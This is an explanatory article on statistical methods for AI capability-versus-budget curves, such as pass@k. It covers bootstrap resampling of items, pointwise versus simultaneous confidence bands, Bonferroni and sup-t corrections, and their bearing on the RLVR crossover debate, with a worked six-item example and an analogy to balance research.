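# Simultaneous bootstrap confidence bands for capability-versus-budget curves in AI evaluations

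## What is a capability-versus-budget curve, and what makes it uncertain?

An AI evaluation measures what a model can do by giving it tasks and scoring the results. The set of tasks is called a benchmark, and each task is an item. The outcome is usually a single score, such as the share of items the model solved. A capability-versus-budget curve instead shows the success rate as a function of how much of some resource the evaluator allows.

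The simplest budget is the number of attempts, or independent tries by a model at an item. The curve then gives the share of items that the model solves at least once in 1, 10 or 100 tries. Another budget is tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. The evaluator caps the length of a response, and a model that hits the cap before giving its answer fails the item. Elicitation effort, the work that evaluators spend on finding prompts, tools or settings that bring out a model's best performance, is the hardest budget to count. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, counted a model as capable of a task if prompt engineering, or further training on a small amount of data, could elicit the ability. Evaluators can at least measure narrow parts of that effort. Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry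 in large language models*, cut the same prompt into tokens in different ways and plotted how often at least one of k versions led to a correct answer. The curve rose with diminishing returns, much as it does with repeated attempts, although the model answered each version deterministically.

The mathematics is cleanest for attempts, so the definitions below start there.

### From attempts to pass@k

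The item success probability is the chance that a model succeeds in one attempt at one item under a fixed protocol, with the same prompt, sampling settings, token limit and scoring rule every time. It is written p for one model and q for another. It depends on the protocol as well as the model. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, stress that a different token limit, answer parser or scorer changes what is being measured. Sampling settings matter too. Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature (the setting that controls how random the output is) for one of their smaller models was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred.

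If the attempts are independent, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. How fast this rises with k depends heavily on p. Chen and colleagues printed three items from HumanEval, their benchmark of 164 hand-written programming problems. A single attempt by their code-writing model, Codex, solved them with probabilities 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Ten attempts would almost certainly solve the easiest, but would solve the middle one with probability 0.84 and the hardest with probability 0.05. A hundred attempts would raise the probability for the hardest to only 0.39.

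Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at an item succeeds, averaged over the items of a benchmark. Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one attempt per item and 70.2% with a hundred.

Nobody observes p, of course. An evaluator makes n attempts at each item, counts the successes c, and has to estimate the curve from those counts. Making exactly k attempts and recording whether any of them succeeded gives the right answer on average, but Chen and colleagues warn that it is very noisy. Their estimator for one item uses all n attempts:

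1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), for any k up to n,

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The denominator counts the groups of k attempts that one could pick out of the n. The numerator counts the groups that consist entirely of failures. The ratio is therefore the share of groups that would have left the item unsolved. With one success in four attempts and k = 2, there are six possible pairs, three of which contain the success, so the estimate is 0.5.

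The estimator is unbiased, meaning that its mean over many repetitions is the true value. Any group of k attempts consists of k independent tries, so all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k. An average over many such groups has the same expectation. Overlap between the groups affects how much the average varies, but not its expectation.

Chen and colleagues show that estimating p by c/n and substituting it into 1 − (1 − p)^k gives values that are too low on average. For an item with p = 0.25 and n = k = 4, the true chance of at least one success is 0.684, but this estimate averages 0.537. The method in effect draws k attempts with replacement from a pool of n, so the same failure can be drawn twice and the k draws are no longer independent tries.

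With n = 4, an item can produce only five possible estimated curves:

| Successes in 4 attempts | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.833 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The curve for a benchmark of m items is the average of m such rows at each budget. A single count c determines an item's whole row, so the item's values at k = 1 and k = 4 are linked.

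### Six items, two models

The rest of the discussion uses a small invented example in which two models each make four attempts at the same six items. Model A succeeds 4, 4, 3, 3, 0 and 0 times, and model B succeeds 2, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 0 times. Averaging the rows of the table above gives model A a pass@k of 0.583, 0.667, 0.667 and 0.667 at k = 1 to 4. Model B's values are 0.333, 0.583, 0.750 and 0.833.

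The difference curve D(k) is one model's pass@k minus the other's on the same items, here A minus B. It too is an average of per-item curves:

| Item | A's successes | B's successes | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | +0.50 | +0.167 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | +0.50 | +0.167 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | +0.25 | +0.167 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | +0.50 | +0.50 | +0.25 | 0 |
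| 5 | 0 | 1 | −0.25 | −0.50 | −0.75 | −1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D(k) | | | +0.250 | +0.083 | −0.083 | −0.167 |

The curves visibly cross. Model A is well ahead with one attempt, slightly ahead with two, and behind with three or four. A crossover occurs when one model is ahead at small budgets and behind at larger ones.

The curves do not cross on any single item, though. At every budget, model A is ahead or level on items 1 to 4 and model B is ahead on item 5. The true curves cannot cross on a single item either. 1 − (1 − p)^k increases with p for every k, so the model with the higher success probability on an item leads at every budget. The overall curves can cross only because each model is better on some items and the budget changes the size of its lead on each. At k = 1, model A's greater reliability gives it a large advantage on items 1 to 4. By k = 4, both models have solved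 all four, and they differ only on item 5.

The score at k = 1 does not determine the rest of the curve. If model A had a success probability of 0.583 on every item, four attempts per item would solve 97% of them. Its estimated pass@4 is 67% because all its successes came from four of the six items.

Curves of this shape are at the centre of a dispute about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains language models by rewarding answers that an automatic check confirms as correct. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that RLVR-trained models lead at small k but their base models overtake them at large k. On 821 olympiad-level mathematics items, the base model scored 10.2% at k = 1 and 69.1% at k = 256. After training with GRPO, a widely used RLVR algorithm, it scored 25.1% and 68.3%,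 a reversal that scores at k = 1 alone would not show. They concluded that the training makes solutions already within the base model's reach more likely, adds no new ones, and often narrows the range of problems the model can solve. Liu and colleagues, as summarised in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026), argue instead that prolonged training keeps the trained model ahead. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found that some items the base model had failed to solve in 256 attempts became solvable during training, but a larger number went from solvable to unsolvable. In the 821-item comparison, GRPO's deficit at k = 256 was only 0.8 percentage points, or about seven items, and three other RLVR algorithms finished very slightly ahead of the base model, though longer training with GRPO widened its deficit to about five points. Yang (2026) points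 out in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* that both sides have treated the visible crossing of the sample curves as an established fact. Whether it is one depends on how uncertain the curves are.

### Two sources of error

In the six-item example, the whole late deficit comes from model B solving item 5 once in four attempts. The study could easily have turned out differently in two ways.

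One source of uncertainty is that the same attempts could have had different results by chance. If model B's true success probability on item 5 is 0.25, four attempts in a row fail about 32% of the time. If all four had failed here and every other count had stayed the same, the difference curve would have been +0.292, +0.167, +0.042 and 0, with no crossover.

The other source of uncertainty is that the benchmark could have contained different items. If its designers had left out item 5, the difference curve on the remaining five items would be +0.35, +0.20, +0.05 and 0, again with no crossover.

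Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, uses "prediction noise" for the error from the attempts and "data noise" for the error from the choice of items. Data noise is easier to overlook because rerunning the same benchmark never reveals it. In Wang's example, two models answer 100 true-or-false questions, and one gets 50 right while the other gets 52. If both models are deterministic, a rerun reproduces these scores exactly. The lead of two is still no evidence that one model is better in general, because another draw of 100 equally good questions would typically move a score near 50 by about five.

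The two errors add up in a simple way, by what statisticians call the law of total variance. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and for the result on a randomly chosen item

total variance = variance between items + average variance within an item.

The between-items term measures how much expected results vary from item to item, and the within-item term measures the scatter that comes from a limited number of attempts. The identity holds at every budget k, whether an item's result is its estimated pass@k or the difference in estimated pass@k between two models. More attempts per item reduce only the within-item term. More items reduce the contribution of both terms to the error in the benchmark average.

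### Two targets

The choice of items counts as error only if the evaluator wants to know about tasks beyond the benchmark. The fixed-benchmark target is the true curve on exactly the items in the benchmark, which are items 1 to 6 in the example. Unlimited attempts at those items would reveal this curve. The task-population target is the true average curve over a wider population of tasks that the items are taken to represent. Six items provide little information about that average curve, however many attempts the models make.

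Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction for ordinary scores in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They call the two quantities benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. According to *New Report*, NIST's announcement of the work, two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so the choice of measure can change the conclusion.

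The correct target depends on the purpose. Wang gives two cases in which only the specific questions matter: a driving-theory test with a published list of questions, and a set of important open problems that someone wants solved. In most evaluations, though, users care about an ability, and the items are a means of measuring it. Some benchmarks nevertheless report intervals that hold the items fixed and reflect only the variation between reruns. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) advises reading such intervals as lower bounds on the uncertainty, which is sensible whenever the claim extends beyond the listed items.

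### Standard error, coverage and the bootstrap

The standard error of an estimate is the standard deviation it would have across many repetitions of the study. A single study is enough to approximate it when the estimate is an average over independently drawn items. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items as random draws from an unseen "super-population" of questions and divides the standard deviation of the results across items by the square root of the number of items. In the example at k = 1, the six per-item differences have a standard deviation of 0.316, so the standard error is 0.316/√6 = 0.129.

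The usual 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which here runs from about −0.003 to +0.503. The 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, which describes averages over many items well. This example has six items, so the interval only illustrates the calculation.

Coverage is how often, over repetitions of a study, an interval contains the true value or a band around a curve contains the true curve. A 95% interval comes from a procedure that is meant to have 95% coverage, though any one interval either contains the true value or doesn't. In each repetition, the models make new attempts at the same items if the target is the fixed benchmark, and at newly drawn items if the target is the task population. An interval can therefore have correct coverage for one target and the wrong coverage for the other.

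The bootstrap, which Bradley Efron introduced in 1979, estimates error by simulation instead of formulas. An evaluator cannot draw thousands of new benchmarks from the population, so the bootstrap draws from the existing items instead. In the example, each redraw picks six items at random from the original six, with replacement, so some can appear more than once and others not at all. Both models' results on an item stay together, which keeps its entire difference curve intact. The evaluator averages the six curves to get a new D(k) at every budget, then repeats the process a few thousand times. The scatter of the redrawn curves around the original curve approximates the original's error around the true curve. Because each item's results include the randomness of its attempts, this scatter reflects error from both the sampling of items and the attempts on them.

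A redraw of items 1, 1, 3, 4, 6 and 6 gives differences of +0.292, +0.167, +0.042 and 0. A redraw of items 2, 3, 5, 5, 5 and 6 gives 0, −0.194, −0.375 and −0.5. The chance that a redraw leaves out item 5 is (5/6)^6, or about one third. Model A is never behind in those redraws, so the crossover seen in the table disappears.

Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a plain benchmark average, where the standard error formula is sufficient and simpler. He makes an exception for complicated estimators, and claims about a whole curve also need more than the formula. A crossover, for example, involves at least two budgets, and a standard error computed at one budget doesn't measure how the error there varies with the error at another. Each bootstrap redraw produces a complete curve, so the bootstrap captures how errors at different budgets vary together.

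## Why do intervals computed one budget at a time mislead about a curve?

An evaluator can calculate a standard error at every budget and draw a 95% interval around each point of a curve. These intervals are pointwise, meaning that the 95% coverage applies to each budget separately. When they are joined into a shaded ribbon, readers can easily mistake them for a band that covers the whole curve. This matters because most conclusions people draw from such plots involve many budgets.

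"Model A is never behind" means that D(k) is zero or more at every budget up to K, the largest one considered. Readers often infer this from a plot in which no interval lies wholly below zero. But that pattern shows only that the study detected no loss, because an interval that straddles zero is also consistent with A being behind at that budget.

"The curves cross" is a claim about at least two budgets, and usually nobody has named them before looking at the plot.

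The claim "gains stop after k" covers every budget from k to K. Taken literally, it is almost always false, because true pass@k keeps rising as long as a single item has a success probability strictly between 0 and 1. It therefore has to mean that the remaining gain is smaller than some stated amount. In *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) write that committing to the most confident tokens first "plateaus Pass@k quickly" in diffusion language models, which can fill in the tokens of a text in any order. Their main results are point estimates without error bars, so a reader can't tell how much further gain is consistent with the data.

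### How often do all the intervals hold?

If the errors at ten budgets were independent, ten 95% intervals would all contain their true values with probability 0.95^10, or about 60%, so at least one would miss in about 40% of studies. Using more intervals can make this worse even if each has a higher confidence level. Buja and Rolke, in *Calibration for Simultaneity*, give the example of 100 independent 99% intervals, which all contain their true values only 36.6% of the time.

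The errors along one curve are not independent, since the same items and attempts supply every point. However they depend on each other, the chance that at least one of ten 95% intervals misses is between 5% and 50%. It is 5%, the error rate at a single budget, if the intervals always miss together. It is 50%, the sum of the separate error rates, if no two intervals ever miss in the same study. A Bonferroni correction guards against this worst case.

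Simulations with dependent errors fall between these limits. *A Pairwise Differencing Distribution Regression Approach for Network Models* (2026), an econometrics paper, estimated a curve at a series of thresholds. As the number of thresholds grew, the share of simulations in which every pointwise interval contained the true value fell, while bands built to cover the curve at all thresholds together kept their coverage at or near 95%. When the range was extended to more extreme thresholds, the pointwise intervals' share fell substantially further.

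### Nearby budgets err together

A small calculation shows the kind of dependence to expect in pass@k curves. Suppose that tasks come in three equally common kinds, with success probabilities of 0.3, 0.01 and 0. An evaluator draws tasks at random for a benchmark and, to exclude attempt noise, learns each task's success probability exactly. The only remaining error is that the benchmark may contain too many or too few tasks of each kind.

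| k | Pass@k if p = 0.3 | Pass@k if p = 0.01 | True average | Correlation with the estimate at k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.010 | 0.103 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.510 | 0.020 | 0.177 | above 0.999 |
| 16 | 0.997 | 0.149 | 0.382 | 0.99 |
| 64 | 1.000 | 0.474 | 0.491 | 0.89 |
| 128 | 1.000 | 0.724 | 0.575 | 0.73 |

At k = 1 and k = 2, nearly all the successes come from the items with p = 0.3. A benchmark with too many of these items gives an estimate that is too high at both budgets, so the two errors are strongly correlated. By k = 128, the model is almost certain to solve those items. It also solves most of the items with p = 0.01, which hardly counted at k = 1, and the estimate now depends heavily on how many impossible items the benchmark contains. Because the estimates at the two ends of the curve depend mainly on different items, the correlation between their errors drops to 0.73.

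These correlations determine how often at least one pointwise interval misses the true value. With enough items for the normal approximation to hold, at least one of the 95% intervals at k = 1 and k = 128 misses in about 8.2% of studies. Including all 126 budgets in between raises this only to about 8.5%. If the errors at all 128 budgets were independent, the figure would be 99.9%.

Buja and Rolke suggest dividing the joint error rate by the pointwise rate to estimate roughly how many independent tests the intervals are equivalent to. Here, 8.5% divided by 5% gives 1.7 for the 128 budgets, and a finer grid would barely change that. The number can be higher for a benchmark with a wider spread of difficulty. It can also be higher for a difference curve, because the items behind a lead at small budgets may be largely unrelated to those behind a deficit at large ones. If the errors at the two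 ends were uncorrelated, at least one of the intervals at those two budgets would miss the true difference in nearly 10% of studies.

The inflation in this example is modest, but the pointwise intervals don't show how large it is. Yang notes that a test for a loss anywhere on the curve rejects too often if it uses the lowest standardised point without accounting for having searched the whole curve for it.

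Pointwise intervals can also hide a change that the data clearly establish. On a benchmark of 200 items from the same three kinds, in their expected proportions, the 95% interval for pass@64 runs from 43.5% to 54.8%, and the one for pass@128 from 51.6% to 63.3%. These intervals overlap even though the gain from k = 64 to k = 128 is 8.3 percentage points, with an interval from 6.7 to 9.9. A reader who sees only the overlap might conclude that gains have stopped by k = 64. The interval for the gain is narrower because much of the error is common to both estimates and cancels in the subtraction. Calculating it requires the correlation between the two estimates, which a plot of separate error bars leaves out.

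### Choosing the budget after seeing the plot

People often read a difference curve by finding the budget with the largest gap and quoting the 95% interval there. That interval no longer has 95% coverage, because the budget was chosen by looking at the results. Suppose two models are equal at all ten budgets tested and the errors are independent. At least one of the ten intervals will exclude zero about 40% of the time, and whenever one does, so will the interval for the gap that is largest in standard errors.

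The size of the gap is misleading too. If ten estimates have independent errors and a standard error of two points each, the highest averages about 3.1 points even when every true difference is zero. Correlation weakens this effect but doesn't remove it. With only two budgets and an error correlation of 0.73, as at the ends of the curve above, the higher estimate averages about 0.6 points.

In Yang's results, DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained by RLVR, fell behind its base model from k = 27 when both answered 1,000 items with responses capped at 16,000 tokens. At k = 256 it trailed by 1.1 percentage points. On 500 new items under the same cap, it stayed ahead at every budget up to 64, the largest tested. The smaller repeat is also noisy, so it does not prove that the earlier loss was due to chance. But it shows that the sign of a one-point gap is weak evidence when someone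 finds the gap by scanning the curve.

A pointwise interval is still the right tool when the budget is fixed in advance. If a product will make ten attempts at each task, its developers need to know pass@10, so they need only the interval at k = 10. A band for the whole curve would be wider there because it also covers budgets they will never use. Choosing the budget on one set of items and calculating the interval on a separate set is equally sound.

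A crossover between two budgets named in advance doesn't need a wider band either. Suppose a researcher commits to k = 1 and k = 256, and will announce a crossover only if the first 95% interval lies above zero and the second below it. If the true curve has no such reversal, the researcher will announce one only when at least one interval is wrong in a particular direction, which happens at most 2.5% of the time. Separate pointwise intervals can therefore establish a crossover between two budgets fixed beforehand, though not one found by searching the curve, so Yang's statement that they cannot establish a crossover is too strong. The same reasoning covers the claim that a model is ahead at every budget, provided that every interval lies above zero. A joint band is needed to claim that a loss exists somewhere, or to bound how large the loss could be at all budgets together.

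### What published error bars support

Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, trained a model with GRPO three times, using a different random seed each time. The paper plots average pass@k for GRPO and the base model at k = 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256. GRPO has a band extending one standard deviation across the three runs on either side of its average, while the base model has no band. The averages match Yue and colleagues' published figures to the decimal, although Zhou describes the GRPO averages as measurements from three completed runs. GRPO is again 14.9 points ahead of the base model at k = 1 and 0.8 points behind at k = 256, where its band extends 0.7 points either side.

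Zhou's bands describe how much the trained model's score varies between training runs on a fixed set of items. The early lead is far too large for that variation to explain. All three runs finished below the base model's 69.1%, at 67.6%, 68.3% and 68.9%. But with only three runs, a 95% interval for the average run, calculated with the Student t distribution that Zhou uses for other comparisons, is about 66.7% to 69.9%, which includes the base score. Even this interval treats the base score as exact and the items as fixed. On 821 items, the size of the benchmark that Yue and colleagues used, a score of 69.1% at k = n = 256 has a standard error of about 1.6 points. The difference between two models on the same items can be estimated more precisely than either score, but the plot has no interval for GRPO minus base. The plot supports the early gain but does not settle whether the late loss is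 real.

The evidence is stronger for Zhou's proposed remedy, which keeps the model close to the base on problems that the base rarely solves. It beat ordinary GRPO by 3.83 points at k = 1 (95% interval 3.55 to 4.12) and by 4.70 points at k = 256 (95% interval 4.45 to 4.95). Each interval has a 5% error rate, so both contain their true values with probability at least 90%. These intervals also reflect only variation between training runs. Zhou's paper does not report intervals based on resampling the items, and leaves those to its released code.

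Strozzi (2026), in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, trained a small model on its own verified solutions to text-manipulation puzzles and reported a crossover between k = 8 and k = 64. On the easier of two sets of 200 tasks, the trained model led by 53.0% to 46.0% at k = 8 and trailed by 61.5% to 68.0% at k = 64. The paper plots error bands only at k = 8, so the loss at k = 64 has no error bar, although Yang cites the work as an example of separate error bars at each k. The bands show one standard deviation across six ways of dividing each task's examples into those the model sees and those held back to check its answer.

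At an equal budget of k = 64, the base model leads the trained model by 6.5 and 5.0 points on the two task sets. Strozzi cites gaps of 15.0 and 11.5 points, which compare the base model's pass@64 with the trained model's pass@8, and argues that they are much larger than the variation between splits, which is about two points. A better argument is that the base model was ahead at k = 64 on both sets in all four independent training runs, so its lead is unlikely to be a fluke of one run. However, the models from all four runs were tested on the same tasks, so their agreement is not evidence about results on other tasks.

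*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) accounts for the choice of items by resampling them 10,000 times, keeping the compared systems' results on each item together. It gives separate 95% intervals at selected budgets. One of its systems, RL-REPLACE, recovers about 90% of the gain from reinforcement learning on competition mathematics at k = 1. At k = 256, it leads the fully trained model by 6.10 points (interval 0.82 to 11.02) and the base model by 5.86 points (interval −0.33 to 10.71). For a budget of 256 fixed in advance, these intervals support a lead over the fully trained model but narrowly fail to support one over the base model. Neither interval shows whether RL-REPLACE stays ahead at budgets between 1 and 256.

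## Is a Bonferroni correction across budgets good enough?

The simplest way to make pointwise intervals hold together is to widen all of them. The Bonferroni correction does this by splitting the permitted error rate equally between the budgets. If an evaluator reads a curve at J budgets and accepts a 5% chance of any miss, each interval gets an error rate of 5%/J. The proof takes two lines:

P(at least one interval misses) ≤ P(interval 1 misses) + … + P(interval J misses)

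= J × (5%/J) = 5%.

The first line holds because the sum counts every study with a miss at least once. A study in which three intervals miss counts three times, so the sum can be too large but never too small. This is true however the errors at different budgets depend on each other.

A lower error rate at each budget means a larger multiple of the standard error:

| Number of budgets | Error rate at each | Multiple of the standard error | Width relative to a pointwise interval |
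|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1.96 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.5% | 2.24 | 1.14 |
| 3 | 1.67% | 2.39 | 1.22 |
| 10 | 0.5% | 2.81 | 1.43 |
| 128 | 0.039% | 3.55 | 1.81 |

These multiples depend only on the number of budgets, so an evaluator who reads a curve at 128 budgets has to use 3.55 whether the errors are independent or almost identical.

The Bonferroni correction makes the band too wide when the errors are strongly correlated, because the intervals then tend to miss in the same studies and the sum of their miss probabilities counts each of those studies many times. In the earlier example of three equally common kinds of task, with success probabilities of 0.3, 0.01 and 0, a multiple of about 2.19 gives the intervals at all 128 budgets 95% joint coverage. With the Bonferroni multiple of 3.55, at least one interval misses in fewer than one study in a thousand. The Bonferroni band is 62% wider than it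 needs to be. Since standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of items, the evaluator would need about 2.6 times as many items to make it as narrow as the band that uses 2.19.

*Simultaneous Confidence Bands* (Montiel Olea and Plagborg-Møller, 2017) shows that, in large samples, many popular bands are the estimate plus or minus a multiple of the standard error, and differ only in the multiple. The sup-t band is the narrowest band of this form that has the stated joint coverage. Its multiple comes from the distribution of the largest standardised deviation along the curve, and lies between the pointwise and Bonferroni values for every possible pattern of correlation (*Near-boundary asymptotics for profile score statistics*, 2026). In the 2017 paper's two economic applications, the sup-t band was about 35% narrower than the Bonferroni band for the response of output to a monetary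 policy shock over time, and 15% narrower for a regression coefficient estimated with different sets of control variables.

### The objection from balance research

*Bootstrap Prediction and Confidence Bands for Frequency Response Functions in Posturography* (Lippi, 2025) argues against Bonferroni corrections on the same grounds, for comparing whole curves in studies of human balance. In the experiments it analyses, a person stands on a platform that tilts irregularly while instruments record how the body sways. A frequency response function describes the relation between the tilt and the sway. For each person it consists of 11 complex numbers, one for each frequency measured between 0.05 and 2.2 cycles per second. Each complex number is a pair of real numbers that together encode how strongly the body sways relative to the platform and how far the sway lags behind it.

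Researchers often compare two conditions by testing each frequency separately, sometimes with separate tests for the two parts of each complex number. Lippi objects that the values of one function are not independent, and that a Bonferroni correction across them can be too conservative, "destroying the power of the experiment". With 22 real numbers per person, the correction raises the multiple to 3.05.

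The usual way to avoid running many tests is to reduce the function to a single number, such as the overall size of the difference between two functions or the difference between their averages. Lippi considers this arbitrary because the experiment gives no reason to choose one such number over another. He makes an exception when the number is itself what is being studied, such as a score for how human-like a robot's balance is.

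The same objection applies to summarising a capability-versus-budget curve by its average height. In the six-item example, the average of D(k) over all four budgets is +0.02, which suggests that the two models are nearly equal. Leaving out k = 1 changes the average to −0.06 and reverses the ranking. Neither average shows that the curves cross. A single number is still the right summary if, say, a developer knows how often users will allow each number of attempts and weights the budgets accordingly.

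### Lippi's alternative

Lippi treats each person's function as one object. The first step turns the 11 complex numbers into a real-valued curve over time. If a and b are the two parts of the complex number at frequency F, that frequency contributes

a cos(2πFt) + b sin(2πFt)

to the curve at time t, and the curve is the sum of the 11 contributions. It contains the same information as the original function, since a Fourier transform recovers the 11 numbers from it. Lippi calls it a pseudo-impulse-response, by analogy with the response of a system to a single brief push.

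The second step is a bootstrap that redraws people together with their whole curves. The program compares the average curve of each redraw with the original average. At every moment it divides the gap between them by the standard deviation across the redrawn people, and it records only the largest result. After 10,000 redraws, it finds the value C that this largest deviation stays below in 95% of cases. The band is the original average plus or minus C standard deviations at every moment. (C multiplies the standard deviation across people, which is larger than the standard error by the square root of their number, so its values are not comparable with those in the table above.)

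How finely the program divides time matters little. At Lippi's settings, a curve has 440 time points, but all 440 values come from the same 22 numbers. A Bonferroni correction for 440 points would use a multiple of 3.86.

Lippi tried the method on the head movements of 18 healthy people, each tested with eyes open and with eyes closed. Subtracting one condition from the other gave one difference curve per person. If vision made no difference on average, the true mean of these curves would be zero throughout. The test therefore rejects that hypothesis if the zero line leaves the 95% band at any moment. It did not reject the hypothesis when the platform tilted through a range of 0.5 degrees, but did at 1 degree. Resampling 1,000 or 50,000 times gave similar results.

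Eighteen people may be too few to detect a modest effect, so the result at 0.5 degrees does not establish that vision is irrelevant to small tilts. The two results also do not show that the effect of vision depends on the size of the tilt, because showing that would require a band around the difference between the two difference curves.

### Prediction bands and confidence bands

The eyes-open test uses a confidence band, which is meant to contain the population's true average curve. Lippi also constructs prediction bands, which are meant to contain the whole curve of one new person. As the sample grows, a confidence band narrows towards the average, but a prediction band doesn't, because people still differ from each other.

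The same distinction applies to the average over a benchmark and the result on a single item. If the six-item example had 600 items of the same kind, the standard error at k = 1 would fall from 0.129 to about 0.013, but the standard deviation across items would stay near 0.316. Claims about which model is ahead on average need a confidence band. A prediction band would be suitable for checking whether a newly written item behaves like the existing ones.

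Lippi tested the prediction bands on 113 functions describing how people's whole bodies swayed. He left out one function at a time, built a 95% band from the other 112, and checked whether the band contained the missing one. It did in 106 of 113 cases (93.8%), which is consistent with the 95% target because chance alone would move the figure by about two percentage points. Lippi also compared the band with the simulated responses of three robot control systems, and only one stayed inside.

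The 93.8% does not directly measure the coverage of the confidence band in the eyes-open test. A researcher can check a prediction band by leaving out one person and seeing whether that person's curve falls inside it. But nobody observes the true average curve, so checking a confidence band requires simulations in which that curve is known.

Lippi adapted the method from research on walking. *Bootstrap prediction and confidence bands* (Lenhoff et al., 1999) aimed for 90% coverage of whole curves. Simultaneous bootstrap bands achieved 86%, while intervals calculated point by point achieved 54%. This is good evidence against uncorrected intervals, but it doesn't show how corrected ones would perform. Lippi argues that Bonferroni is too conservative but does not run a corrected test on the same data. A second paper, *Statistical Tools for Frequency Response Functions from Posture Control Experiments*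 (2025), repeats the argument without measuring how conservative the correction is.

The size of the loss depends on how correlated the errors are. Hassler, Pohle and Zahn (2025) point out in *Simultaneous Inference Bands for Autocorrelations* that the Bonferroni and sup-t bands are virtually identical when the errors are independent, but that the Bonferroni band can be considerably wider when they are not. If the errors at the 11 frequencies were only weakly related, Lippi's objection would matter little in practice. It matters more for pass@k because the errors at neighbouring budgets are strongly correlated.

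### From people and frequencies to items and budgets

Lippi's method applies to evaluations with few changes. Items replace people, budgets replace frequencies, and the difference between two models' estimated pass@k on an item replaces the difference between eyes open and eyes closed.

Pass@k doesn't need to be converted to a time curve, because it is already a real number at every budget. Lippi's band shows when two conditions differ, but balance researchers want to know at which frequencies they differ. He therefore transforms the part of the band that excludes zero back into frequencies, and warns that this distorts the result by adding frequencies that the original signal didn't contain. A band drawn directly over budgets is easier to read because it shows where one model is ahead without this step.

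Lippi's second paper covers groups of different people, such as patients and healthy volunteers. The method resamples each group separately and builds a band around the difference between the two averages. In a simulated example with 30 people per group, one group's hip and ankle joints were 60% stiffer, and the band excluded zero. The equivalent in AI evaluation is comparing two models that attempted different items.

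Some evaluations report two quantities at each budget, such as success rate and cost. Two separate 95% bands could leave up to a 10% chance that at least one of them is wrong somewhere. To get a joint guarantee, the evaluator divides every deviation by its own standard error, so that percentage points and dollars are on the same scale, and then takes one maximum over both quantities and all budgets. Both bands then use the same multiple of their standard errors. *Confidence Regions for Multiple Outcomes, Effect Modifiers, and Other Multiple Comparisons* (2025) describes such a shared multiple. In its two-parameter example, the multiple was about 2.23, almost the same as Bonferroni's 2.24.

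The gap becomes very large with many related comparisons. In one analysis, Yang asked how a pass@k comparison would change if some share of the base model's failed, cut-off responses had been correct. The joint band covered 101 possible shares at each of 128 budgets, or nearly 13,000 comparisons. Its multiple was 2.86, while a Bonferroni correction would have required about 4.62.

### The measured cost for pass@k

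Yang also ran simulations to measure what Lippi had only asserted, comparing two tests of whether an RLVR-trained model performs worse than its base model at any budget. The first tests each budget separately and applies a Bonferroni correction. The second uses the lowest standardised point on the difference curve and calibrates it with a bootstrap that preserves the correlations between budgets. Each simulated study had 1,000 items, and each model attempted every item 256 times.

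A test's size is its false alarm rate, here how often it reports a loss when the two models' true curves are identical. Its power is how often it detects a real loss. Yang simulated the real loss from a fit to the results of ProRL, another RLVR-trained model with 1.5 billion parameters. ProRL was 14.1 points ahead of its base model at k = 1 and 0.9 points behind at k = 256.

| Test at a permitted error rate of 5% | Size | Power |
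|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 0.015 | 0.11 |
| Joint bootstrap test | 0.052 | 0.22 |

The Bonferroni test had a false alarm rate less than a third of the allowed rate, and it found the loss half as often as the joint test. With 400 simulated studies, the two power estimates have standard errors of about two percentage points, much less than the gap between them. Even the joint test missed the loss in nearly four studies out of five, so changing the correction would not have given this design adequate power. The two-to-one ratio is specific to this case, because both tests would nearly always find a large enough loss.

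The correlations have to come from the data because the hypothesis of no loss doesn't determine them. Yang illustrates this with two budgets. If the two standardised errors are always equal, the lower one falls below −1.645 in 5% of studies. If they are always opposite, it falls below −1.96 in 5% of studies. Bonferroni uses −1.96 in both cases, which is too strict in the first and exactly right in the second.

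The choice of correction can decide whether a study finds a crossover. Yang compared DeepScaleR with its base model on 1,060 competition problems, with responses capped at about 32,000 tokens. At k = 128, DeepScaleR was 2.0 points behind, and the sup-t band ran from −3.6 to −0.4 points. The band extended about 2.55 standard errors either side of the estimate, both for a grid of ten budgets and for all 128. Bonferroni uses 3.55 standard errors for 128 budgets, which would widen the interval at k = 128 to between −4.2 and +0.3. The loss would no longer be established there, or at any other budget for which Yang prints the band. For ten budgets, Bonferroni uses 2.81, so the upper limit at k = 128 would be −0.2 and the loss would still be established. To match the precision of the sup-t band, an evaluator using Bonferroni would need about 21% more items with ten budgets and 94% more with 128.

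### Where the correction is good enough

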